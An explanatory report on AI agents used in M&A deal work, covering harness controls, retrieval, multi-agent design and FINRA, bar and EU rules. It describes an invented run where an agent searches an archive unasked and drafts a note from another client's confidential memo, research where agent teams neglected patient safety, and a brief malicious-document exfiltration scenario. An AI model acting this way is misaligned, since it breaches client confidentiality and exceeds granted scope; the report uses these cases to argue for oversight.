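# AI agents that act across a firm's systems in deal work, and the oversight they need

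## What separates an agent from a chat session

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal. Banks, law firms and investment firms now use agents on live transactions. These agents search the firm's stored documents, update valuations, draft letters and, in some set-ups, send them. A chatbot built on the same model returns text, and a person carries out the remaining steps.

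It is hard to say how far the change has gone. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of US brokerage firms have told their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers all generative AI, and the portion that involves agents is unknown. In July, Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) described agents used in trading, treasury and wealth management at large banks, and identified advisory work as the next area for them. Vendors are already selling products for advisory work. Lucy (2026), in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*, covers a September product that connects company data from firms such as PitchBook to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.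 Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise some skepticism about all such claims because banks have no clear definition of "agentic" and no good way to measure the return.

### The parties and papers in a deal

When an owner puts a company up for sale, the company is called the target and each potential buyer is called a bidder. Both sides hire advisers, usually a bank and a law firm, to value the business, read its contracts and negotiate. Before seeing anything sensitive, each bidder signs a confidentiality agreement, which limits who may read the seller's documents and how they may use them. The seller then opens a data room, a controlled online store where bidders can read confidential documents.

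Some of the information in a deal is inside information, meaning material facts about a company that are not public and that people may not trade on or pass on freely. In a large firm, one team often holds such facts while another must not learn them, so the firm keeps an information barrier, the rules and technical blocks that stop confidential information from passing between teams. FINRA (2025) lists effective barriers among the good practices it has seen at brokerages, in that case to stop traders from trading ahead of orders they should not know about.

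In an invented example, a firm advises a listed industrial group that wants to buy a manufacturer for about 180 million euros and faces other bidders. Four years ago the same firm advised the manufacturer on a refinancing, and its archive, a searchable store of documents from past and present work, still holds confidential papers from that job. The firm owes it to the manufacturer to keep those papers secret, and the buyer has no right to see them. The deal team runs an agent that has access to the archive, the valuation spreadsheet, the team's email and the data room.

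### How the loop runs

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text it is given. In a chat session, a person types a request, the model returns an answer, and the person carries out any further steps. For example, a junior banker working on a deal might paste in a page of accounts and ask what has changed since the last quarter. A wrong answer does no damage until the banker uses it.

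An agent also needs tool calls and a harness. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run an operation such as a search, a file edit or an email. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its state and enforces limits. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how an agent works. The agent starts from a command or a discussion with the user, plans, and then works independently. At each step, it uses the result of its last action to judge its progress. It can pause for a person at a checkpoint or when it is blocked, and it stops when the task is complete or it reaches a limit such as a maximum number of steps.

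On the invented deal, a short run might go like this:

1. An associate sets the goal: bring the valuation up to date with the accounts that the seller posted this morning, and draft a note to the buyer about the change.
2. The model writes a plan: find the accounts, compare them with the valuation model, correct the inputs, write the note.
3. It issues a tool call to search the data room for management accounts. The harness runs the search and returns the file.
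4. The accounts put yearly operating earnings at 19 million euros, where the spreadsheet has 20 million. A second tool call overwrites the cell. At nine times earnings, the value falls from 180 million to 171 million.
5. A fall of 9 million needs an explanation, so the next tool call searches the archive for the manufacturer's name. The top result is a memo from the old refinancing about a large customer that was likely to leave.
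6. The model drafts the note, gives the customer as the probable cause, and saves the draft in the team's email.
7. With the plan finished, the model returns a closing message that contains no tool call, and the harness ends the run.

The associate could have predicted every step but the fifth. Nobody asked for a search of the archive, and it was not in the plan; it followed from the result of step 4. One more tool call, to send the email, would put the manufacturer's confidential papers in front of the buyer. (Words like "choose" and "plan" are shorthand here for computation. They imply nothing about intention.)

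*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, formalizes the loop. An agent has a policy π, which is the language model, a memory M, a set of tools T, a set of verifiers V and an environment E. At step t, the agent takes an observation oₜ from the environment and retrieves the relevant memory mₜ. The model then proposes an action sampled from π(· | oₜ, mₜ), the verifiers check it, and a tool executes it if it passes. Execution changes both E and M before step t + 1 begins. Because each proposal is sampled from a probability distribution, two runs of the same task can involve different actions, so a clean test run is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for ordinary software. The check happens between proposal and execution, which is the last point at which anyone can stop an action before it has an effect.

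### What changes for oversight

The most obvious difference is that an agent changes things outside the conversation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, observes that harm from chatbots often comes through a user acting on their output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Some changes are hard to undo. A deal team can restore an overwritten spreadsheet cell from an earlier version of the file, but it cannot recall an email that the buyer has read. Even reading a document can reveal information, because data rooms commonly log which bidder opened which document, and a seller can learn a good deal from that log.

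Agents also run for a long time. Anthropic sells a hosted service for them, Claude Managed Agents, and gives the example of a valuation reviewer that works through a month-end close lasting several hours. Small error rates add up over such a run. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, a 100-step run would be error-free only about 37 per cent of the time. Actual results can be better or worse than this, because an agent can notice and repair a bad result but can also build many later steps on an early mistake.

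An agent also has more direct access to the firm's systems. In a chat session, the banker opens a file under their own login and decides what to paste in. An agent's harness stores credentials, the passwords or keys that open each system, and uses them whenever the model issues a call. Anthropic's hosted service includes a managed vault for these credentials. The agent can therefore open whatever its account can open, at any hour, including files that no one on the deal team knew were there, such as the refinancing memo.

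An agent also keeps notes, summaries and files between steps. These make long tasks possible, but a confidential sentence read at step 5 can end up in a document written at step 50, when the search that found it is long out of view. If the agent keeps them after the task ends, the sentence can end up in another deal.

Finally, an agent can act before anyone has read the reasoning behind the action. In a chat session, nothing happens until the person has the answer in front of them, whereas an agent pauses only where someone has set the harness to pause. Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that gave the user no way to get involved once a task had begun, and six business platforms whose agents could start from an event such as an incoming email and finish with no person involved. Ten of the 30 agents showed a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary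 of the reasoning. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop a run. These counts come from public documents up to the end of 2025, without any testing, so a missing entry may mean only that the vendor published nothing. The survey covers the general tools that firms build on and leaves out companies' internal systems and specialist products such as legal-analysis agents, so it offers little direct evidence about agents on deals.

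### Fixed automation, drafting tools and settings

Firms ran unattended software long before language models. A script that copies new data-room files into the deal folder every night, renames them and emails the team changes outside systems and uses stored credentials, but it doesn't choose its own steps. Anthropic uses that choice to distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the path, while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow can still include a language model, for example to summarise each new file. The owner of a workflow can list what it might do before switching it on, but nobody can write a complete list for the agent that went looking in the archive.

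Anthropic, which sells agents, recommends the simplest design that works. Its guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where their predictability is useful, and agents for open-ended tasks, where nobody can say beforehand how many steps are needed. It also warns that agents bring higher costs and compounding errors. In deal work, a scripted workflow can file new data-room documents, while working out why an earnings figure changed is closer to a job for an agent.

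A drafting assistant, by contrast, may read a great deal and write fluently, but it leaves its text for a person to accept, change or discard. This removes the danger of sending the buyer an email that no one at the firm has read. But an assistant that can search the whole archive can still show a deal team a memo from behind an information barrier, and the barrier is breached as soon as someone reads it.

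A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is an agent, because the same product can act as a drafting tool for one task and an agent for the next. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, in five levels that run from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They place ChatGPT Agent at several of these levels because it handles both passive questions and series of actions on live websites in the same window, and they warn that users may not foresee which requests will trigger those actions. In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, actions require approval by default, but an agent started by an automatic trigger can run without approval.

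Finance products work the same way. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across financial services* (2026) describes firms that use Claude for chat and research and also build agents on it, with deal work among the uses. Anthropic's ready-made finance agents, such as one that drafts pitchbooks for client meetings, come as plugins to its desktop tools or as hosted agents, and Anthropic leaves firms to adapt the approval flow. According to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents*, the plugin runs beside an analyst's own software, the hosted version can handle a deal process lasting several hours on its own, and in both cases users approve the work before it reaches a client or a filing. The claim about approval comes from Anthropic's announcement and describes how the product should be used, so a firm would have to check its own settings to know whether that approval step is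 in place.

Usage data also suggest that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest unattended runs of Anthropic's coding agent nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could already work with more autonomy than people were giving them. Those were coding sessions from early 2026, so the run times are weak evidence about deal work today, but the inference applies better. On the invented deal, the team could turn its agent into a drafting tool by removing its permissions to edit the spreadsheet and send email. The team could also make the agent much harder to watch by adding a trigger that runs it whenever the seller posts a document.

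### FINRA's definition

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the regulator's annual oversight report of December 2025, defines AI agents as systems or programs "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks on behalf of a user". FINRA adds that an agent can interact with an environment, plan, make decisions and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". A chat session leaves the person to complete the task. An agent also differs from a nightly script, which follows predefined rules. FINRA expects agents to be faster than traditional process automation, and perhaps cheaper.

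The word "autonomously" in the definition is loose, and the better reading includes agents that need human approval. On that reading, the deal team's agent counts whether or not it can send emails itself. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 blog post, that agents operate with varying degrees of autonomy and oversight. FINRA's list of agent risks begins with agents that act without human validation and approval, which makes little sense as a risk if every agent lacks approval by definition. Ruppert also restates the definition with the phrase "without human intervention". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude an agent that waits for a banker to approve each email, and a firm could avoid the label by adding an approval button.

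*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, finds a sharper boundary in the same text, between tools for search, summary and drafting and systems that complete multi-step tasks. The boundary is less clear in FINRA's own wording, and less clear still in its newest report, for 2027, where the passage that Almazora quotes extends the concern to agents that complete even single-step tasks "with minimal or no human validation". Deal work has no category of its own among the six types of agent that Ruppert lists. The nearest is process automation, where an agent makes decisions within set parameters and coordinates actions across several systems. The label makes little legal difference, since FINRA presents these texts as observations that create no new requirements, and holds that its existing rules apply to an agent as they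 do to any other technology.

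## Building the agent over a reasoning model and the firm's archive

Most firms rent a language model for deal work rather than train their own. They then build or buy the software that connects it to their documents, gives it instructions and limits what it can do. A firm controls the agent mostly through that software.

A request from the invented deal shows how the parts work together. The seller has posted a draft purchase agreement with a price-adjustment clause, which changes the final price if the manufacturer's working capital on the day of sale differs from a target. Working capital is stock plus unpaid customer invoices, less what the company owes its suppliers. The target here is 30 million euros. Under the draft, the seller pays only for the part of a shortfall above 2 million, so if working capital were 27 million, the buyer would recover 1 million of the missing 3 million. The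 associate types, "Find our earlier price-adjustment clauses and redraft this one."

### What each part does, and which parts can enforce a rule

The reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must include everything the model needs for a given step in the input it sends. Training makes the model likely to follow an instruction in that input, but cannot guarantee it.

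Every tool call passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to enforce a rule. If its code blocks all email to addresses outside the firm, nothing in the model's input can override the block. *Managed Agents*, a guide to the tool settings in Anthropic's hosted service, describes an "always ask" policy that pauses the session before a tool runs. The policy does not apply to custom tools, so a firm that writes its own tool for uploading bids also has to write the check.

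A harness can enforce a rule only if code can check it. Code can easily check a recipient's address, but not whether a paragraph draws on the old refinancing memo. A rule also has to cover every route to the same result. Blocking the email tool achieves little if the agent can run programs with an open internet connection.

Connectors link the agent to the firm's systems and to outside data. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives agents a common way to call the operations a system offers. As Anthropic's *Claude for the financial industry* explains, the agent queries the provider's system directly rather than an uploaded copy, which matters to firms with strict rules on where data may sit and who may use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of its developer kits above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year.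 The July 2026 version of the standard lets a connected system display its own interactive screens inside the agent's application. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), actions that start on those screens go through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. A connector can also enforce a rule by leaving an operation out. If it offers only search and reading, the agent cannot upload anything through it.

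The archive index is a searchable copy of the firm's documents. It can also enforce access rules if the search first removes files the deal team isn't allowed to read and then ranks the rest.

Written task instructions describe the job and the firm's way of doing it. Vendors call a reusable set of these instructions a skill. A skill for redrafting clauses might tell the agent to draw only on signed agreements, use the current draft's defined terms and leave out figures from other clients. Good instructions can improve the work a great deal, but they can't guarantee that the agent will follow them. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the documentation for its hosted service, suggests telling the agent to describe its plan and wait for a go-ahead before it starts a large run of agents. It also warns that the service has no approval step at that point, "so nothing enforces this".

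A main agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further instances of a model. In Anthropic's service, each subagent has its own conversation history, but all of them share the same files and stored credentials. The separate histories keep each input short, but they are not an information barrier, because any subagent can open a confidential memo that another has saved to the shared folder. A firm can restrict a subagent by listing only the tools it needs. By default, however, the main agent can also create subagents on the spot with all the main agent's tools, so a firm that relies on restricted subagents has to switch this option off.

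Memory consists of notes that the harness saves and returns to the model in later inputs. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Dreaming, a scheduled process in Anthropic's service that goes through past sessions and stored notes, extracts patterns and revises the notes. This is useful for house style, but each confidential deal needs its own memory. The harness can enforce this separation because it controls which notes it loads.

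The credential store holds the keys to each system. Anthropic keeps it separate from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, and a proxy fetches a key only when a call needs one. If a malicious document got the model to print everything in its working environment, the output would contain no keys. The agent also cannot log in to a system unless the store holds a key for it.

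### How retrieval works

Retrieval finds passages in the archive and places them in the model's input. It is a main reason financial firms want agents. In a 2026 survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which Anthropic cites, 42 per cent of financial firms were using or assessing agents, and 56 per cent of those named knowledge management and retrieval as a top use.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and labels them with details such as the client, the date, the clause number and whether the document is a draft or a signed version. Short passages allow precise matches but lose context, while long ones can bury the relevant sentence. It works best to split contracts at clause boundaries.

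The software then indexes the passages in two ways. A word index records which passages contain each word. The usual scoring formula, BM25, gives a passage credit for every query word it contains, with less credit for each repeat. It also gives rare words more weight and corrects for passage length. A simple version of the rare-word weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the archive and n is the number containing the word. Suppose "true-up", a trade term for a price adjustment, appears in 40 of 200,000 passages and "price" appears in 60,000. Their weights are 8.5 and 1.2, so a match on "true-up" counts about seven times as much. Word search works well for names and defined terms, but it fails when lawyers use different words for the same thing. For example, a search for "price adjustment" can miss a clause headed "completion accounts".

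The second index uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a passage, after training that places texts with similar meanings close together. The search computes an embedding q for the query and compares it with the embedding p of each passage by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers in each list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. This method can find the "completion accounts" clause, but it is poor at detecting small differences that matter in a contract. For example, "the seller shall pay" and "the seller shall not pay" often have very similar embeddings.

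Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding up 1/(60 + rank) across the two lists. A clause ranked third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317. One ranked first by words and twelfth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/72, or 0.0303, so it ends up lower. A slower model may then compare the query with each of the top few dozen passages and reorder them. None of these scores reflects whether anyone signed the clause, so the search has to filter on the labels for that.

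Finally, the harness places the best passages in the input, each with an identifier, and prompts the model to attach the identifier to any statement that relies on that passage. Software can check that the identifier is real and that quoted words appear in the source. A person or another model must read both the passage and the statement to decide whether one supports the other.

### The price clause, step by step

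On the associate's request, the parts might work together like this:

1. The harness builds the first input from the drafting skill, the request, the seller's clause and this deal's memory, which includes a note of the 30 million target.
2. The model returns a tool call to search the archive for price-adjustment clauses from deals where the firm advised the buyer. The harness confirms that the agent may use this tool and adds a filter for files that the team may read.
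3. The credential store supplies the key, the connector passes on the query, and the index returns ten passages. Two come from signed agreements.
4. Several passages have the heading "completion accounts". The model searches again with that phrase and finds a third signed agreement.
5. All three agreements excuse small shortfalls, but once a shortfall passes the threshold, the seller pays all of it. The model redrafts the clause in the same way and cites the three precedents. At 27 million, the buyer would recover the full 3 million.
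6. A subagent with read-only tools compares the redraft with the rest of the seller's agreement. It reports that Schedule 4 excuses any shortfall caused by low stock, and the main agent adds a note for the associate.
7. The harness saves the redraft as a new file and adds a line to the deal's memory. The audit log now holds every call from the run.

Software enforced the filter in step 2, the use of the key in step 3 and the subagent's read-only access in step 6. The preference for signed agreements was only a line in the skill, so the model might have used one of the other eight passages on another run.

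### Common faults and their signs

The agent could easily retrieve the wrong version of an agreement, because an archive may hold a dozen versions with almost identical wording. Their search scores will be almost identical too, so the top result may be a superseded draft that the other side rejected. Warning signs include "draft" or "v3" in the file name, leftover brackets or comments, a missing signature date and a later file with nearly the same text. Filtering for signed versions is safer than telling the agent to use them, if someone labelled the files correctly.

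Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception. Without step 6, the associate would have had a redraft that looked complete even though Schedule 4 still excused the seller. If low stock explained the whole 3 million shortfall, the buyer would recover nothing. Phrases such as "subject to" and "except as set out in" are signs that text may be missing, as are capitalised terms whose definitions were not retrieved.

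A third fault comes from putting several clients' documents in one input. The redraft might name the right buyer but use a target of 24 million from another client's contract. That figure would be wrong for this deal and disclose that client's terms. A simple program can check for this fault by searching the redraft for any number, name or currency that appears in no document from the current deal.

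Citations can mislead as well. Suppose the agent's covering note says that buyers "normally" recover the whole shortfall, with a link to one signed agreement. The clause is real, but one contract cannot show what is normal. Reviewers should be wary of a sentence that is broader or firmer than its source, and of a single citation after several claims. Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026) points out that a source link makes checking easier but cannot establish that the software found every exception. A reviewer who opens every link would catch the unsupported "normally" but could still miss Schedule 4, because nothing in the draft links to it.

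### Anthropic's templates and Legora's platform

Anthropic released ten templates for finance agents in May 2026. Its *Agents for financial services* describes each as a package of skills, connectors and subagents. The templates cover pitchbooks, meeting briefs, company earnings, financial models, market research, valuation reviews, ledger reconciliation, month-end closing, statement audits and client identity checks. None is for redrafting contracts. Deal teams may have more use for a new connector to SS&C Intralinks data rooms and a companion set of banking skills, which covers buyer lists, merger models and instruction letters to bidders.

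In addition to the promise of human sign-off, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), the guide that comes with the template files, states that the agents do not execute transactions. But the templates are text files, and the guide invites firms to swap the connectors and edit each agent's scope, so a firm could add a connector that sends email.

In May, delegation to subagents was still a preview feature of the hosted service. In the newest configuration it is on by default, along with "dynamic workflows", in which the main agent writes a program that runs many agents in the background. One of Anthropic's examples is a contract reviewer that gives each contract to one agent and then has a second agent look for what the first one missed. Under the suggested instructions, if an agent cannot read a contract, the reviewer lists it as not covered, which helps keep gaps from going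 unnoticed.

The price-clause request is closer to the work Legora targets. Legora, founded in Stockholm in 2023, sells AI tools to law firms and company legal departments, and in May 2026 it launched what it calls an agentic operating system. Its parts largely match the ones above. Legora describes a harness that routes tool calls, manages memory and selects models, along with search across document systems and knowledge bases. For control, it lists role-based access, a record of every tool call and file access, and "ethical walls", a common name for information barriers in law firms. The platform also draws on each firm's playbooks, precedents, client history and negotiated positions, according to Legora's launch announcement. Those positions are both valuable and risky because they show what a client conceded in private, which its next counterparty would like to know.

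In Legora's example of a data room with 100 documents, the agent makes a plan, sends subagents through eight practice areas in parallel, pauses where it needs a lawyer's judgment and completes a draft report in forty minutes. Legora gives no error rate for this example. In October, it added its own version of skills. Move the Needle reports that 97 per cent of weekly active Legora users at Linklaters, a large law firm, were using the agent within a month of its rollout. This suggests quick adoption there but is little evidence of the quality of the agent's work.

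### Beside an analyst or unattended

Anthropic's finance templates use the same instructions and skills whether they run beside an analyst or unattended, so the choice mainly affects how soon someone can notice a mistake. An associate who follows the search results can reject an old draft before the agent bases a clause on it. If the agent runs overnight, the associate finds a finished document in the morning, several steps after the mistake was made.

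Unattended agents can do work that no one would stay to supervise. Anthropic suggests them for jobs that span a whole book of deals or run every night, and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces scheduled runs for the hosted service. In Legora's example, a marked-up contract arrives at midnight, and by morning the agent has reviewed every change and drafted a response. Running agents on a central service can also improve some controls. Anthropic's includes permissions for each tool and a log where compliance staff can inspect every call. A firm that gives up live supervision may therefore gain better records, although these mostly help after the agent has acted.

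On the invented deal, the agent could sensibly compare new data-room documents overnight, with read-only access and a report as its only output, and redraft the price clause only when the associate is present. Anthropic's deployment guide similarly recommends starting with document-heavy work in a standard format and advises against pilots on novel or high-stakes work.

### One agent or several

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) argues that a single agent handles most business workflows well. Several agents are most useful when the work divides into independent parts, such as 100 separate contracts, because each agent can work from a short input and all can run at once. Several agents can also behave worse than one. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a team can act harmfully even when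 developers have trained each agent to behave well.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500. No program could meet both goals, because the test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating only the 27 needed for the safety goal would bring the average cost to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents favoured. In one set-up a single agent did everything, and in the other a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers tested five Claude models and typically ran each set-up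 about 30 times per model.

The teams caught fewer cases than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from a single agent's results, or from the same team's results on another task.

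Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, were less likely to test the whole program and so found less of the harm, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. This figure calls for some caution because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome beforehand, though it had to support each label with a quotation. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

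Group chats helped only partly and unevenly, and reviews of each agent's work were unreliable even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any file. The safety lead restored testing and repair, while the specification barely affected either and probably helped by making each agent's decisions more cautious.

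Srinivasan and colleagues also tested ten consulting proposals, which are closer to deal work. Some were routine, and others involved requests such as evading sanctions. A language model scored the results for ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead was enough to bring the team above the single agent's score. The gaps between teams and single agents were smaller with most of the other models. All the models came from Anthropic, which has since released newer ones, and both software tasks set goals that no design could satisfy together, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to what would happen on a deal.

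If one subagent redrafts the price clause while another handles the schedules, each can do its own part well and still leave the stock exception in place. A single agent is better for that clause because all the relevant text fits in one input. For a large data room, several agents make sense if one is responsible for the combined report and all of them work from a short statement of what the client cannot accept. This lead agent is still a model following instructions, so it adds no enforceable limit. It also has to read everything on the deal, so its access is the most important to restrict to that deal.

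## Who answers for what the agent does

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty, break a contract or lose a licence. When it does something wrong on a deal, responsibility falls on the firm, the professionals who used the agent or the client they were acting for. A firm needs to know who answers for what before deciding what the agent may open and send.

Much of what regulators have published about agents is advice. The binding rules are mostly older and apply to any technology. They vary by country and type of firm, so the firm in the invented deal would have different duties depending on whether it was a US broker-dealer, a law firm or a European bank.

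### What FINRA requires and what it suggests

The main binding rule for a US broker-dealer is FINRA's Rule 3110, on supervision. It covers deal work directly, because *3110. Supervision* includes advising on a merger or acquisition in its definition of investment banking services. The firm must have written procedures for a registered principal, a supervisor qualified with FINRA, to review its investment banking transactions and correspondence and record the review. The firm can decide which items need close review based on their risk. If it lets some correspondence go out unread, it must train staff in the procedures and check afterwards that they follow them.

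Rule 3110 does not require a person to approve every email before an agent sends it. But the rule lets firms leave some correspondence unread on the assumption that they can train their staff. The nearest equivalent for an agent is testing, and FINRA has not said how much testing would be enough.

The rule requires a record that identifies the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered persons but remains responsible for all of it. It is less clear whether a firm could delegate to an automated reviewer (a separate model that checks each proposed action). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) accepts that firms may use generative AI to review correspondence, and says their procedures should then address the model's reliability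 and accuracy. The safer reading is that a model can sort the messages, but a principal is still responsible for the result.

Records must also show who prepared each outgoing message and who reviewed it. An entry that names only "deal agent" would be of little use to an examiner. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) describes one solution, used at the bank BNY. The bank has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins, and it assigns each one to a human manager who is responsible for its training and quality control. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own activities, so a principal who runs the agent needs somebody else to review its work.

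FINRA Rule 2210 requires communications with investors to be fair and balanced and not to omit facts whose absence would mislead. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* reports FINRA's position that a firm is as responsible for a message written by AI as for one written by a person. Notice 24-09 applies FINRA's rules to third-party products too, including AI features embedded in them. A broker-dealer could not defend itself to FINRA by blaming Anthropic or Legora, though it might have a contract claim against the vendor.

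FINRA's annual oversight reports have a different status. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the 2026 edition was the first to discuss the risks of agents. FINRA warns of agents that act without approval or exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", of reasoning that is hard to trace, and of the disclosure or misuse of sensitive data. The invented run had elements of all of these: nobody asked for the archive search, and the note did not indicate the source of its explanation, which was another client's confidential memo.

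The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, how to track and restrict its actions, and where to involve a person, but it sets no thresholds and adds no requirements. According to Almazora, the 2027 edition is more concrete, suggesting that firms keep an agent's access narrow, log its activity in detail, settle who can shut it down, and bar it from systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. A deal agent could stay out of all three kinds of system and still email a confidential memo to the buyer, so a deal team would need to add email and the data room to its own list.

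Suggested practices can still matter in a dispute because Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed". A firm that ignored a risk its regulator had publicly identified would find it harder to show that its system met that standard.

### Which parts of a run are records

Broker-dealers must also preserve the business communications they send and receive, and any approvals of them, for at least three years under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*. The rule clearly covers an email from the deal team's agent to the buyer and the associate's approval of it. It is unsettled whether the rule also covers the associate's instructions to the agent and the text the model wrote while carrying them out.

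Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives the arguments for and against retaining these exchanges. One argument against is that a prompt resembles a database search or a spreadsheet command, while communication normally takes place between people. Another is that the rule covers only communications about the firm's "business as such", which may exclude some internal work. The arguments for retention are that prompts travel to an outside company whose staff may sometimes read them, that the exchange reads like an internal memorandum, and that it can show how the firm reached a decision. Without a record of the exchange, staff could also hide their shortcuts from an examiner.

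Prompts to agents resemble searches less than prompts to chatbots do. "Find our earlier price-adjustment clauses" is close to a query, but "bring the valuation up to date and send the buyer a note" is an instruction to do business. A firm would normally keep a record of that instruction if it were emailed to a junior banker.

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether prompts and outputs count as records. Diamond and Sheridan think large fines are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, but add that a later administration could take a harder line. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, asked the SEC to reduce the range of electronic communications that firms must retain. Saurack reports that firms are meanwhile moving towards treating prompts and outputs as records. That is sensible for deals, since a supervisor needs the full log anyway to see what the agent did.

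### What lawyers owe

The American Bar Association (ABA) addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to the new tools. It chiefly covers competence, confidentiality and supervision, but also communication with clients, honesty to courts and reasonable fees. On competence, the D.C. Bar quotes the requirement that lawyers have "a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the tools they use. The opinion is advisory, and the binding duties are in each state's rules of professional conduct.

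On confidentiality, the ABA was most concerned about tools that learn from what users type, because one client's facts might then appear in work for another. It advised lawyers to get informed consent before putting a client's information into such a tool. The JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, describes the opinion as following earlier guidance on cloud computing, which let lawyers use outside technology if they took reasonable steps to protect client information.

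An agent with access to the archive creates the same danger even without being trained on its contents. In the invented deal, the refinancing memo could reach the buyer through an ordinary search, so a vendor's promise never to train on the firm's data would not prevent this. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which addresses agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court, warns that an agent connected to email and document systems may disclose information across matters, and says that lawyers must carefully limit such access.

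California has the firmest rules on what an agent may send. A lawyer must not deploy an agent in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information", including by email, filing or data transfer, without appropriate safeguards and human review. An agent also may not communicate legal advice or make substantive legal determinations without meaningful supervision by a lawyer. More autonomous agents require stronger oversight, and lawyers should reassess the system as it changes. They must also consider telling the client how they plan to use AI and follow any restrictions the client sets. If the deal team were California lawyers, their agent could redraft the price clause for a lawyer to check but could not email it to the seller unreviewed.

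The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) is milder, calling it "prudent" to make an agent's autonomous actions subject to a lawyer's approval. It concerns chatbots that deal with potential clients. In its example, an agent sends someone an engagement letter because this furthers its goal of signing up clients, and the recipient could reasonably believe that they now have a lawyer.

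Oregon and California also differ on the source of the duty. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that Oregon applies the rule on nonlawyer assistance to the company that provides the service and does not treat the agent itself as an assistant. California says that the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". California's approach suits a firm that builds its own agent better, since the only outside provider to supervise may be the company that supplies the model.

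### The EU AI Act and the financial regulators

The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses, most of which it lists in Annex III. The finance entries cover assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. The legal entry covers AI that helps courts or out-of-court dispute resolution bodies interpret and apply the law. Valuing a company, searching a data room and redrafting a purchase agreement are not on the list, so ordinary deal work falls outside these duties.

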